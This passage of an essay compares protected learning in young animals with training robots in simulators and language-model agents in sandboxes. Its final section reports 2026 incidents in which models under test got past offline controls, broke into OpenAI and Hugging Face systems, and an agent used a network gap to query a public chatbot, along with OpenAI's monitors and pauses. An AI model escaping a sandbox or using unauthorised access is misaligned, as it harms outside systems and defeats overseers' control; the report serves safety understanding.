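Stephanie Moriceau and Regina Sullivan reported the original experiment in 2006. They paired an odour with a mild electric shock for pups that were either alone or with their mother. Pups trained alone later avoided the odour, while those trained with their mother preferred it. *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology* gives the age range for this switch as 10 to 15 days and attributes it to corticosterone, a stress hormone. The mother's presence lowers the pup's level of the hormone, which reduces activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in learning fear. When Moriceau and Sullivan supplied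 corticosterone directly to the amygdala, pups learned to avoid the odour even beside their mother.

So a mother's presence changes what a pup learns from pain, but it is much less clear that the pup is seeking information. *A comparative evaluation of the role of olfaction in attachment* offers another explanation for similar behaviour in younger pups. In their first ten days, pups approach an odour paired with shocks just as they approach one paired with stroking, probably because they have to stay close to their mother however roughly she treats them. The mother's presence may keep this kind of learning going for a few more days. If so, the pup approaches the odour out of attachment rather than curiosity.

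Curiosity and attachment learning predict different behaviour. If one odour always came with a shock and another never did, both would be equally informative, so a curious pup should investigate both. Its curiosity should fade once it knew what each odour meant. A pup learning attachment should prefer the odour it had met with strong stimulation beside its mother.

Researchers have found a similar switch in preschool children, who preferred a cue paired with something unpleasant if their mother had been with them, and disliked it if they had been alone. Liking whatever is near the mother is usually harmless for both rats and children, because she is usually somewhere safe. But here they learned to like a cue for something unpleasant, which could mislead them once they leave home.

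### Harsh childhoods

If protection lets children explore for longer, those who grow up with danger or neglect might stop sooner. In *Early Adversity and the Development of Explore–Exploit Tradeoffs* (2023), Willem Frankenhuis and Gopnik suggest that early experience sets the balance between exploring and exploiting, and that adversity may make children shift to exploiting earlier, with lasting effects on the adult mind.

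Such a shift could be an adaptation. A young animal can use its early surroundings to predict what it will face later. Gopnik gives the example of water fleas, which look for signs of how many predators are around before developing with or without a protective helmet. A child who learns early that mistakes are harmful may likewise be right to settle for what works, if the world stays dangerous.

A simpler explanation is that hunger or fear keeps a child from exploring only while it lasts. Exploration should then recover once the child is safe, whereas an early commitment should persist even in a good home. This is hard to test because researchers cannot assign children to harsh homes, and those homes may also differ in income, illness and the genes that parents pass on. The experiment with blocks shows why a lasting shift could do harm even if it began as a sensible response, since someone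 who avoids every black block never finds out that most of the danger has gone.

### When instruction narrows discovery

Parents who teach may also limit what their children find out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested this with 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. Each child received a toy made of coloured pipes that did four things. Pulling a tube made it squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes held mirrors that showed the child's face in reverse.

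For 25 of the children, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made the toy squeak. The other 60 were in three groups of 20. The first group saw the same lesson, but the experimenter broke off immediately afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. The second group saw her discover the squeak as if by accident. The third saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

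| What the child saw | Average time playing | Different kinds of action | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Apparent accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Children who received the complete lesson spent 68% of their time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after the interrupted lesson and 38% after the apparent accident. They found fewer of the other functions, but only partly because they stopped playing sooner. Children who saw the accident played only slightly longer and found many more. Even in the first minute, children who had the complete lesson tried fewer kinds of action than the others.

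Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children were reasoning well. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy only squeaks or that it squeaks and lights up. An accidental squeak could happen with either toy, so it does not help the child decide. But a helpful teacher who knew about the light would probably show it. If there is a 10% chance that she would leave it out, a lesson about the squeak alone raises the probability that the toy only squeaks from 50% to 91% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)). In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson for another child, but not after overhearing one for an adult. An adult may already know about the other functions, so the teacher would have less reason to show them.

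Narrowing exploration is harmful only if the neglected actions were worth trying. All the children's options were harmless, so exploring less could only reduce what they learned. With a live scorpion, a lesson that stops a young animal from trying other ways to pick it up may save the animal's life. But the learner stops exploring because it takes the teacher's silence as evidence that there is nothing more to know, which is dangerous if she has left something out.

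Supporters of *guided play* reply that adults can help without giving the answer. In guided play, an adult chooses the materials and the goal and asks questions, while the child decides what to do. In *Taking Shape* (2013), Kelly Fisher, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues randomly assigned 70 four- and five-year-olds to learn about geometric shapes through guided play, direct instruction or free play. The guided-play group learned the most and was still ahead a week later.

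That result shows that children can learn a chosen lesson well without being told it outright, but it does not directly answer Bonawitz and colleagues, who measured whether children found things that nobody had set out to teach. In their study, children who saw a demonstration in an interrupted lesson found nearly twice as many other functions as those who saw the same demonstration in a complete one, apparently because they had no reason to think the teacher had finished. A parent may therefore be able to pass on a warning or a useful technique and still leave a child curious, provided the child understands that there is more to find. Meerkat helpers avoid the problem in another way, because a pup given a stingless scorpion still has to work out how to hold it.

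## When lessons from a protected youth hold in a dangerous adulthood

A meerkat pup that has practised on stingless scorpions will one day meet one that can sting. Some of what it learned will still be true, but some may have been true only while adults protected it from the consequences of its mistakes. Rajendra and Gokhale built the predator model from the opening example to find out when protected learning still helps an adult. Few earlier models could address this. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2020), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, reviewed models of the stages of life when experience affects an animal most, and called for more models in which the environment changes during an individual's life.

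### One predator in two environments

As in the opening example, the predator meets safe or dangerous prey, and a failed attack on dangerous prey injures it. The predator's energy ranges from 0 to 100, and every search uses some of it. The predator may also die of causes unrelated to hunting, and this risk grows with time, so a slow recovery is dangerous in itself.

Rajendra and Gokhale first calculated the best choice at each energy level with dynamic programming, as Mallpress and Špinka did in their model of play. If dangerous prey is fairly common but hard to catch, the predator should ignore it. If dangerous prey is very common and nearly always caught, the predator should ignore safe prey at most energy levels. If dangerous prey is very common but hard to catch, the predator should attack everything, because it might starve while waiting for something safe. Between these extremes, the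 best choice depends on hunger. A predator with moderate reserves can risk attacking dangerous prey, but a nearly starved one cannot, because an injury could kill it.

The predator does not know any of this at first. It corrects its estimates by the rule given earlier, a form of *temporal-difference learning*, in which what an outcome indicates depends partly on other estimates. Teichmann, Broom and Alonso (2014), in *The Application of Temporal Difference Learning in Optimal Diet Models*, wrote out a common version for a predator deciding whether to eat prey that may be toxic:

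new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action *a* in state *s*, α is the learning rate, and *r* is the immediate reward. The next state is *s′*, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a predator with 5 units of energy attacks dangerous prey, an action it values at 0.40, and fails. An adult loses all 5 units to the search and the injury, and dies. That outcome is worth 0, so with α at 0.1 the estimate falls to 0.40 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.40) = 0.36. A juvenile loses only 2 units. If it values its best action with the remaining 3 units at 0.30, and γ is 1, its estimate for the attack falls only to 0.40 + 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.40) = 0.39.

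Rajendra and Gokhale define the *protection level* as the loss from injury in adulthood minus the loss from injury in youth. They set the adult loss at 4 units, so a juvenile that loses 1 unit has a protection level of 3. The kinds of prey, their frequency and the chance of catching them stay the same throughout life. When youth ends, the loss from injury jumps to the adult level, and the predator keeps learning until it masters the adult task.

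### How cheap injuries can teach the wrong policy

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how protection can change which policy is best. A predator succeeds if its energy reaches 4 units and dies if it falls to 0. At each step it can take safe prey, which always adds 1 unit, or attack dangerous prey, which adds 3 units 60% of the time. When an attack fails, an adult loses 2 units and a juvenile loses none. The predator also has a 10% risk of dying from other causes at each step.

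An adult with 2 units dies if its attack fails, so attacking gives it a 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% chance of success. Taking two safe meals instead gives it a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance. A juvenile with 2 units can keep attacking until it succeeds, so its chance of success, V, satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4V). This gives V = 84%, so attacking is better for the juvenile.

| Energy | Best prey for a juvenile | Best prey for an adult | Adult's chance of success with the juvenile policy | Adult's chance with the adult policy |
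|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous | Safe | 54% | 73% |
| 2 | Dangerous | Safe | 54% | 81% |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 90% | 90% |

A juvenile that has perfectly learned the task it faces under protection will risk its life as an adult whenever it is hungry. More practice under the same protection would only reinforce the mistake.

If attacks succeed 95% of the time, however, the best policy at both ages is for the animal to attack dangerous prey when it has 1 or 2 units and take safe prey when it has 3. A juvenile with 2 units still overestimates its adult prospects, because its chance of success is 89.5% now and will be only 85.5% in adulthood. This does no harm, because attacking remains the better choice.

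### Measuring what the adult has gained

Rajendra and Gokhale simulated 10,000 lives for each set of conditions. *Adult performance* is the average reward a predator earns in the adult environment using what it learned in youth, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. If a random policy reached full energy in 40% of episodes and the best policy in 80%, a predator that reached it in 70% would score 0.75. To isolate the effect of protection, they subtracted the score of a predator with an equally long but unprotected youth from the protected predator's score.

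*Re-learning time* is how long the adult then takes to reach the best policy and accurate estimates. An adult that already acts correctly may still need this time to correct its estimates, as the predator with the exaggerated prospects would. Re-learning time shrinks as youth gets longer, roughly in proportion to e⁻ᵛᵀ, where *v* is the *learning speed* and T is the length of youth, in units of the time a complete beginner would need to learn the adult task without protection. A youth of length 0.5 cuts re-learning time to 61% of what it would be with no youth if the learning speed is 1, and to 37% if it is 2.

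### Where protection works and where it stalls

Where dangerous prey is common and the predator usually catches it, a long protected youth (T = 2) produces nearly optimal adults at every protection level that Rajendra and Gokhale tried. Protection also speeds re-learning under these conditions. This fits the small example with 95% success, in which failures were too rare for the harm they caused to affect the decision.

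Where dangerous prey is common but usually escapes, protected predators perform better as adults than unprotected ones after a short youth (T = 0.1). As youth gets longer, the protected predators' performance levels off below the optimum, and unprotected predators overtake them. Stronger protection makes the advantage after a short youth more widespread and the shortfall after a long one larger.

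A beginner can learn an adult task faster in an environment that misrepresents it. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests why, in an analysis of machines that must learn without having their situation reset. When rewards are rare, a beginner seldom reaches the states that a skilled learner would pass through, so it learns little about them. An easier environment can bring it into those states despite its bad policy. Rajendra and Gokhale's predator, for example, earns a reward only at full energy. When injuries drain little energy, even a clumsy juvenile probably gets near full energy often enough to learn what to do there.

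Under other conditions, protection mainly affects re-learning. It sometimes speeds re-learning when dangerous prey is moderately common and moderately easy to catch, but usually slows it when capture is unlikely. The two effects occur over roughly equal ranges of conditions, and both grow stronger as protection increases.

Rajendra and Gokhale conclude that a highly protected youth brings some benefit under nearly all conditions, but they define benefit broadly. They count protection as beneficial if it improves performance after a short youth, speeds re-learning, or leaves adults about as good after a long youth as they would have been without protection. A predator that improved quickly at first could therefore count as having benefited even if it ended up a poor adult.

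### What protection has to preserve

Rajendra and Gokhale call the condition for success "structural similarity" between youth and adulthood. The small example makes this condition more exact. Protection can change how good every choice is without doing harm, as long as the best choice in each situation stays the same. It misleads when the best choice under protection is a bad one in adulthood. Engineers face a related mismatch, the sim-to-real gap, when a policy trained in a simulator performs worse in the real world.

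The amount of protection the young receive is a poor guide to whether what they learn will hold in adulthood. When injuries in youth carried no penalty, learners acquired the right policy if attacks succeeded 95% of the time but the wrong one if they succeeded 60% of the time. To judge whether protection will prepare its young, a parent would have to know how often they will fail as adults as well as how much harm each failure will do.

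Even a perfect lesson about how to treat each kind of prey is of little use to an adult that cannot tell them apart. Rajendra and Gokhale's predator can always tell dangerous prey from safe prey. The predator in the model by Teichmann and colleagues cannot tell toxic prey from harmless mimics by sight, so it has to learn from what it eats. Under some conditions it keeps eating so much toxic prey that it would do better to avoid both kinds. A young predator that met only harmless mimics would have no reason to hesitate when it met the toxic species.

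### The case for gradual exposure

When youth and adulthood differ too much, progress under complete protection is fast at first but stops short of the optimum. Progress under full danger is slower but continues. Rajendra and Gokhale infer that a juvenile should do best with strong protection that is reduced before its progress stalls. Gokhale says in the University of Würzburg's *Survival training in a safe space* (2026) that gradually increasing the risk "bridges the gap" between a safe youth and the real world.

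In the small example, an intermediate stage with slightly less protection could correct the lesson without the full danger of adulthood. Suppose attacks still succeed 60% of the time, but a juvenile now loses 1 unit when an attack fails, instead of nothing. The adult policy is then already the best one, and a juvenile with 2 units survives its injury.

However, a juvenile with 2 units has an 81% chance of success with safe prey and about 80% if it attacks, so it would need a great deal of experience to notice the difference. For an adult the gap is 27 percentage points, which is much easier to notice but far more dangerous to discover. A good sequence of stages has to make mistakes serious enough to learn from without making them fatal.

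This argument for gradual exposure is an inference from the model. In Rajendra and Gokhale's simulations, protection stays constant throughout youth and then ends abruptly. A direct test would reduce protection in several steps for some simulated juveniles and keep it constant for others over the same total time. It would also vary the timing of each step. By the model's logic, a parent should reduce protection when the juvenile stops improving, which may happen at different ages in different juveniles.

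Rajendra and Gokhale illustrate their argument with meerkat helpers, which bring pups more intact prey as the pups grow. But killing or disabling a scorpion makes it easier to catch as well as safer, whereas protection in the model changes only the consequences of failure. The meerkats therefore fit the general idea of gradual exposure better than they fit the model.

Rajendra and Gokhale suggest that evolution could also correct for a youth that is too safe without changing the environment, by enabling juveniles to learn the best adult policy directly while still protected. A cub might do this by reacting to a small bite as if it were a serious one.

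An experiment with simulated mice suggests how this might affect behaviour. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) compared eight real mice with reinforcement learners in a simulated copy of their arena. A robot chased the real mice and puffed air at them when it caught them. The real mice reached their goal uncaught 86% of the time and the simulated ones about 80%. The real mice waited near the entrance and kept to the walls, while the simulated mice took direct routes that brought them close to the robot. When Han and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the simulated mice's bad experiences by 200, those mice took more varied routes and kept closer to the walls, but still did not wait as the real mice did.

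Treating small injuries as worse than they are could therefore replace some gradual exposure, but the animal would have to inherit the right degree of exaggeration. Too little would leave it reckless as an adult, and too much would make it give up prey worth hunting. Evolution can set the degree only for dangers its ancestors met, so gradual exposure should matter more where the dangers change.

### Predictions across species

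If Rajendra and Gokhale are right, the way parents protect their young should depend on the dangers of adult life. They propose comparing related species to see, for example, whether jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, such as *Portia*, spend longer learning than those that hunt safe prey, or whether wolves that hunt bison develop differently from social carnivores that hunt smaller animals.

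To answer such questions, biologists would have to estimate the quantities in the model. Diet records could show how common dangerous prey is, hunting records could show the success rate at each age, and wounds and deaths after attacks could show how harmful failure is.

A longer youth in species that hunt dangerous prey would only weakly support the model, because animals that hunt large prey are often large themselves, and large animals take longer to grow up. More specifically, the model implies that species whose adults usually catch their dangerous prey could do well with long and constant protection, while species whose prey often escapes or fights them off should expose their young to danger in steps. A study that compared only the length of youth would not detect this difference.

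Rajendra and Gokhale suppose that ancestral human life included hunting large, dangerous animals and dealing with complex social hierarchies in which mistakes had serious consequences. They predict a long protected childhood, gradual exposure to realistic risks, and an ability to apply lessons from one setting in another. This agrees with Gopnik's view of childhood as a time for exploring, but she also holds that children think differently from adults and are more motivated to explore. The predator in Rajendra and Gokhale's model learns by the same rule all its life, so human childhood could be useful for the reason they give even if Gopnik were wrong about children's minds.

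They also predict that, if protection speeds learning by encouraging exploration, the brain's dopamine system should respond more strongly to new experiences in juveniles than in adults, and juveniles should change their policies faster. Stronger responses in juveniles would not confirm this, because age alone could cause them. Biologists would also have to show that the responses depend on protection.

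### Deaths that the model leaves out

The predator in the model keeps what it has learned when it dies, so it can die many times before it reaches the best policy. Learning speed and re-learning time therefore don't reflect how many real animals would have died while learning. Adult performance does reflect the danger of a bad policy, because an episode that ends in death earns nothing.

Re-learning time can make protection look harmful even when it saves lives. Suppose mastering the adult task takes 100 attacks on dangerous prey, each with a 1% risk of death. A predator with an unprotected youth makes 50 of these attacks before adulthood and 50 after. A protected predator makes its first 50 attacks in safety but learns less from them, so it needs 80 more as an adult. Protected predators therefore take longer to re-learn, but 45% of them survive their training (0.99⁸⁰), compared with 37%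 of unprotected predators (0.99¹⁰⁰). Protection would lower survival only if re-learning took more than 100 attacks.

The model's results show how well lessons carry over to adulthood, but not how many juveniles a protected youth saves. Counting the deaths avoided would strengthen the case for protection where it speeds re-learning in the model, and could reverse the verdict against it where it slows re-learning.

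Real animals may also need fewer mistakes than the simulated predator. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, mice avoided the robot after a single puff of air, whereas the simulated mice typically needed several. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the real mice's evolved readiness for danger, which the simulated mice lacked. If young predators learn as quickly from an injury, fewer would die without protection than the simulated learning times suggest. But a puff of air is harmless, whereas an injury could kill a young predator before it can use what it learned.

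Mallpress and Špinka's model of play, which counts deaths, also includes food from parents. Young hunters in the model chose play less than 5% of the time if their parents stopped feeding them before time step 10 of 200. In Rajendra and Gokhale's model, injuries do less harm to juveniles than to adults, but juveniles get no food from parents, so they can starve while they learn. Feeding them would prevent some of those deaths, but it could also teach them to underestimate how dangerous hunger will be later.

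### Fixed skill and false confidence

In Rajendra and Gokhale's simulation, the predator learns which prey to attack, but its chance of catching dangerous prey never changes. Because its skill is fixed, it cannot develop false confidence in that skill, though it can still underestimate the harm from a failed attack when it grows up. Rajendra and Gokhale acknowledge that letting skill change would show whether practice on disabled prey builds ability or "creates false confidence".

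Protection that makes prey easier to catch can mislead a juvenile, even when injuries are as harmful as they will be in adulthood. In the small example, suppose the juvenile catches the disabled prey it practises on in 95% of attacks, but will catch healthy prey in only 60%. It will learn to attack when it is hungry, although as an adult it should take safe prey instead.

Practice could also have the opposite effect. If it raised the success rate against healthy prey from 60% to 95%, a policy learned under complete protection would become the right one for the adult. Because the model holds skill fixed, it may overestimate the drawbacks of protection for species that improve greatly with practice, and underestimate them for species that practise on prey much easier than the prey they hunt as adults.

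Biologists could look for false confidence in young predators that have just lost their parents' protection. If practice on disabled prey has made them overconfident, they should attack healthy prey more often than equally skilled animals without that practice, and fail more often than their willingness to attack would suggest. If practice has made them more skilful, they should succeed more often against the same prey. Biologists would need to record the outcomes of attacks as well as their number, because skilled and overconfident hunters may both attack often.

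## Training machines in simulators and sandboxes

A machine can make many fatal mistakes and keep what it has learned, like Rajendra and Gokhale's simulated predator but unlike a real cub. Its policy is a set of numbers in a file, which engineers can save, copy and load into another robot. A simulated robot can fall down the same staircase a million times, and the simulator puts it back at the top after each fall.

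### What is fatal for a machine

When an animal dies, everything it has learned is lost. A robot that falls down the stairs may be beyond repair, but its learned policy survives if someone has saved a copy. The worst outcomes in machine learning are therefore usually broken hardware, injured people, and lasting effects outside the training setting, such as a deleted archive or money sent to a stranger.

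Amodei and colleagues give the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They ask only that the harm from exploring not outweigh its long-term value, so a few broken mop handles may be acceptable, but a fire is not.

Copying a trained policy also creates a danger that animals don't face. A cub with a bad habit mainly endangers itself, but if a company loads one policy into ten thousand robots, they will all make the same mistake when they meet the same unfamiliar situation.

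Unlike a protective parent, a simulator can make failure as harmful as it will be later. The juvenile predator that needed 4 units of energy learned the wrong policy because it lost nothing when an attack failed. A simulated predator could lose the full 2 units, die, and start again with a lower estimate of the value of attacking. It would learn the adult policy without any animal getting hurt.

A simulator can penalise failure heavily, so it is more likely to misrepresent what causes failure than how serious failure is. Play has the opposite strengths, because a cub that wrestles its brother uses a real body on real ground, but the consequences of losing are unrealistically mild.

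### From the simulator to the robot

Suppose engineers want a four-legged robot to carry parcels across a warehouse. They would typically go through five steps.

1. They build the simulator. They describe the robot's shape, weight, joints and motors, and the floor it will walk on. A physics program then calculates where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later, and repeats this for as long as the episode lasts. The engineers also choose the reward, such as a point for each metre walked and a large penalty for falling.
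2. They train the policy. Thousands of simulated robots practise at once, at first with almost random movements. A fall ends the episode and resets the robot. The learning algorithm gradually changes the policy to favour actions that led to more reward.
3. They test the policy without letting it change any further. They use floors and loads that were not part of the training, and often a second simulator, because a policy that depends on a quirk of the first will probably fail in the second.
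4. They transfer the policy to a real robot, usually at low speed, with a harness to catch it and a person ready to switch it off.
5. They correct the simulator. They compare its predictions with recordings of the real robot, change whatever disagrees, and train again.

Only the last two steps put anything real at risk, and by then the robot is past the early stage of learning, when mistakes would be most dangerous.

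Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, then ran them on real robots. The simulated training included rough ground and random pushes. Fast training also helps with safety, because engineers who can retrain a robot in minutes have less reason to accept a policy that is nearly right.

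### Why simulated skill can fail in the world

The sim-to-real gap has many causes. A simulator might treat a floor as equally slippery everywhere, or a leg as perfectly rigid. It might also simulate motors that respond instantly, while real motors take a few hundredths of a second. A robot that has learned to catch its balance with instant motors may push at the wrong moment and make a stumble worse. Contact is particularly hard to simulate, because a tiny error in where a foot touches the ground can change the rest of the movement.

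Training tends to widen the gap, because it favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors. Suppose 100 policies would all score 50 points in the real world, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The highest simulated score will be about 75 on average. An engineer who picks that policy will expect 75 points and get 50, even though the learning algorithm has worked perfectly.

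A clean record in a simulator is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The 3/*n* rule puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for trips in that simulator, so more simulated trips would lower the bound without providing any information about the failure rate on a real floor.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in which it controlled all the cars. Their simulator produces 42 years of driving experience an hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy never learned from recordings of human drivers, yet it outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

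No learner could get so much experience on real roads without causing many crashes. But the 17.5-year figure comes from simulated roads, and the policy could still do much worse on real ones. The benchmarks are better evidence that its skill would transfer, because other people designed them and some of the situations came from recordings of real traffic. However, the recorded drivers cannot react to the policy's car, because it wasn't there when they were recorded.

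### Measuring and correcting

The most direct way to narrow the gap between the simulator and the real machine is to measure the machine. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, because the motors of their four-legged robot were too complicated to describe accurately with equations. They recorded more than a million measurements while the robot moved its legs for less than four minutes, and used them to train a neural network to predict the force each motor would produce. They then added this network to the simulator and trained policies there that made the real robot run faster than before and get up after a fall.

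Measurements can go out of date, however. Motors warm up, feet wear smooth, and a robot that engineers measured without a load may later carry a heavy parcel.

Engineers can also use recordings of the trained robot to correct the simulator. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this for humanoid robots that imitate athletes' movements. They first trained a policy in a simulator and recorded a real robot running it. They then trained a second network to adjust the simulated robot's actions so that its movements matched the recordings. Finally, they trained the original policy further in the corrected simulator and ran it on the real robot again, without the second network. This reduced errors in the robot's movements by up to 52.7%.

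The athletic movements overheated the motors during recording, and two robots were damaged in the experiments. More generally, a simulator is most valuable for movements too dangerous to practise on a real machine, but those are also the movements for which engineers can collect the least real data to check it.

Another option is to fine-tune the policy by letting the real robot keep learning. This avoids having to explain why the simulator was wrong. But it brings back the dangers of exploring on a real system, though the robot is fairly competent by then.

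### Training in many simulators at once

Engineers who cannot find out exactly how the real world behaves can train a policy in many slightly different simulators. This is called *domain randomization*. At the start of each episode, the computer randomly chooses settings such as the friction of the floor, the weight of the load and the delay of the motors. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

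J(π) = Σ p(ξ) × R(π, ξ)

Here ξ is one combination of settings, p(ξ) is the probability of choosing it, and R(π, ξ) is the average total reward that policy π earns in a simulator with those settings. Σ means adding up over all combinations. If a setting can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral. Ordinary simulator training is the special case in which one combination has probability 1.

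In this invented example, the warehouse robot can walk in four ways and loses many points if it falls. The first three numbers in each row are its average rewards on different floors.

| Way of walking | Dry floor | Damp floor | Wet floor | Average if all floors are equally common | Average if 50% are dry, 40% damp and 10% wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | −20 | −3.3 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 7 | 6 | −3 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
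| Slow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Test the floor, then choose | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

A robot trained only on simulated dry floors would learn to move fast and would keep falling over on wet ones. If it had to choose one speed for all floors, training on equal numbers of wet and dry floors would make it slow. It would then be safe on both, but on a dry floor it would earn 6 points less than it could. Too much variation in training can make a policy overcautious.

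The best speed also depends on how common wet floors are. If only 10% of the simulated floors are wet, medium speed has a better average score than slow speed, although it loses points on wet floors. Medium speed may be acceptable if a fall only scratches the robot, but not if the robot could land on someone. An average over simulators can hide a rare disaster, just as the average reward per trip did for the delivery robot. To avoid this, engineers can increase the penalty for a fall or choose the policy whose lowest score in any simulator is highest.

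In the last row, the robot gives up one point to take a careful first step, then walks at the best speed for the floor it finds. This beats any fixed speed, whichever set of probabilities the engineers use. The careful step is a small act of safe exploration, learned in a setting where mistakes did no harm. The robot's policy needs some memory to do this, because the robot has to remember how slippery the floor was.

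In an early landmark, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a simulated five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to face a given way. They randomly varied the size of the block, the friction, the strength of the motors and many other settings. On the real hand, a policy trained with all this variation reached a median of 13 target positions in a row before it dropped the block or ran out of time, compared with zero for a policy trained without variation.

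Because of the variation, the policy needed about a hundred years of simulated practice, compared with about three years to reach the same level in a simulator that never changed. A physical hand would have worn out long before completing a hundred years of practice, but many computers working in parallel simulated it in about 50 hours.

### Is this training for the unexpected?

Špinka and colleagues see play as training for the unexpected. Training a machine with random variation looks much like this, since both the animal and the machine practise under changing conditions.

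In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a later project with the same robot hand, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) started with a single simulator and automatically widened its range of settings whenever the policy did well enough. The real hand could then keep turning the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with two fingers tied together, or while someone prodded it with a toy giraffe, although training had included none of these. It solved only about 20% of the most thoroughly scrambled cubes.

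An algorithm written by engineers widened the range of conditions in the robot hand's training, whereas a goat kid leaping along a cliff sets at least some of its own challenges. The hand's training is therefore closer to the graduated exposure that meerkat helpers provide than to self-handicapping.

A simulator also offers a narrower range of surprises than the real world, because it varies only what its designers thought to vary, within limits they chose. If it varies the friction but the floor never gives way, the robot gets no practice with collapsing floors. The robot may cope anyway, as the hand coped with the giraffe, but nobody has a good way to know beforehand. A kid on a real cliff can meet loose stones, gusts of wind and anything else that happens there, and any of these could kill it.

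A robot trained with random variation may recover smoothly from a push, but that is no evidence that play helps animals cope with the shock of an accident, because the robot's training does not depend on anything like fear.

Andrychowicz and colleagues could train policies for the same robot hand with and without variation, while keeping everything else the same. Biologists who study play can seldom make such a clean comparison, so research on machines is far ahead on this point. The experiment shows that varied practice can make a learner more robust, but not that animals play for this reason or that play gives them enough of the right kind of variety.

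### Sandboxes for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running code, opening files, searching the web or sending messages. It has no body to damage, but it can still do lasting harm by deleting a company's records, publishing private data or breaking into someone else's computer.

Engineers can train an agent that acts through computers on a real computer, without simulating any physics. A sandbox is a real computing environment cut off from anything the learner could damage. Suppose a company wants to train an agent to handle customer complaints. The agent uses the same database software as the staff, but works on a copy of the database filled with invented customers. Its emails go to a dummy mailbox, and its refunds go to accounts that hold no money. Network controls block connections to the outside. After each episode,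 the engineers restore the computer from a saved copy, which erases the agent's changes.

If the agent deletes the customer list during training, it receives a low reward, and the next episode begins with the list intact. The tools behave as they will in real use, so the sandbox differs less from reality than a simulated leg does from a real one. People are harder to reproduce, and an invented customer may never lose patience, contradict an earlier email or try to trick the agent into paying a refund.

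When a simulated robot falls through a badly modelled floor, nothing outside the physics program is affected. An agent in a sandbox runs real code on a real machine, so a gap in the barrier around it can let its actions affect other people's computers. The barrier matters more than the ability to reset the sandbox, because a reset restores only what is inside and cannot recall a message that has reached a stranger or undo a break-in at another company.

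A tighter barrier usually makes practice less realistic, though. For example, engineers can give an agent a stored copy of the web to learn to search, but its pages go out of date, and the agent cannot use them to book a flight or get an answer from another person.

### How OpenAI's sandboxes leaked

In 2026, several incidents showed how hard it is to keep a capable model inside a sandbox. The first serious one at OpenAI happened in July, during an internal test of cybersecurity skills. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report based on OpenAI's own accounts, models got past the controls meant to keep them offline. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models from Anthropic, a rival developer, also gained unauthorised access to systems during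 tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that these models had not strictly escaped, because they had accidentally been left with internet access.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, it set out new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), including that no single failure should be enough to let a model reach the internet. Automated monitors would watch models that used tools in training and evaluation, which OpenAI estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them. If an alert suggested a breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

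Another breach occurred on 20 September, when an agent learning to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and put a question to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements OpenAI had made after the July break-in were not enough.

The monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the run. The question to the chatbot was much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it showed that the agent could reach the internet, and a different agent might have used the same gap to do something worse.

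OpenAI had relied on a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also depended on monitoring detecting any successful attempt. Only the monitoring worked as expected, which is a good reason not to rely on a barrier alone.

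OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and stopped them from using tools while it closed the gap and tested the system further. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model may behave in new ways.

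### What OpenAI changed

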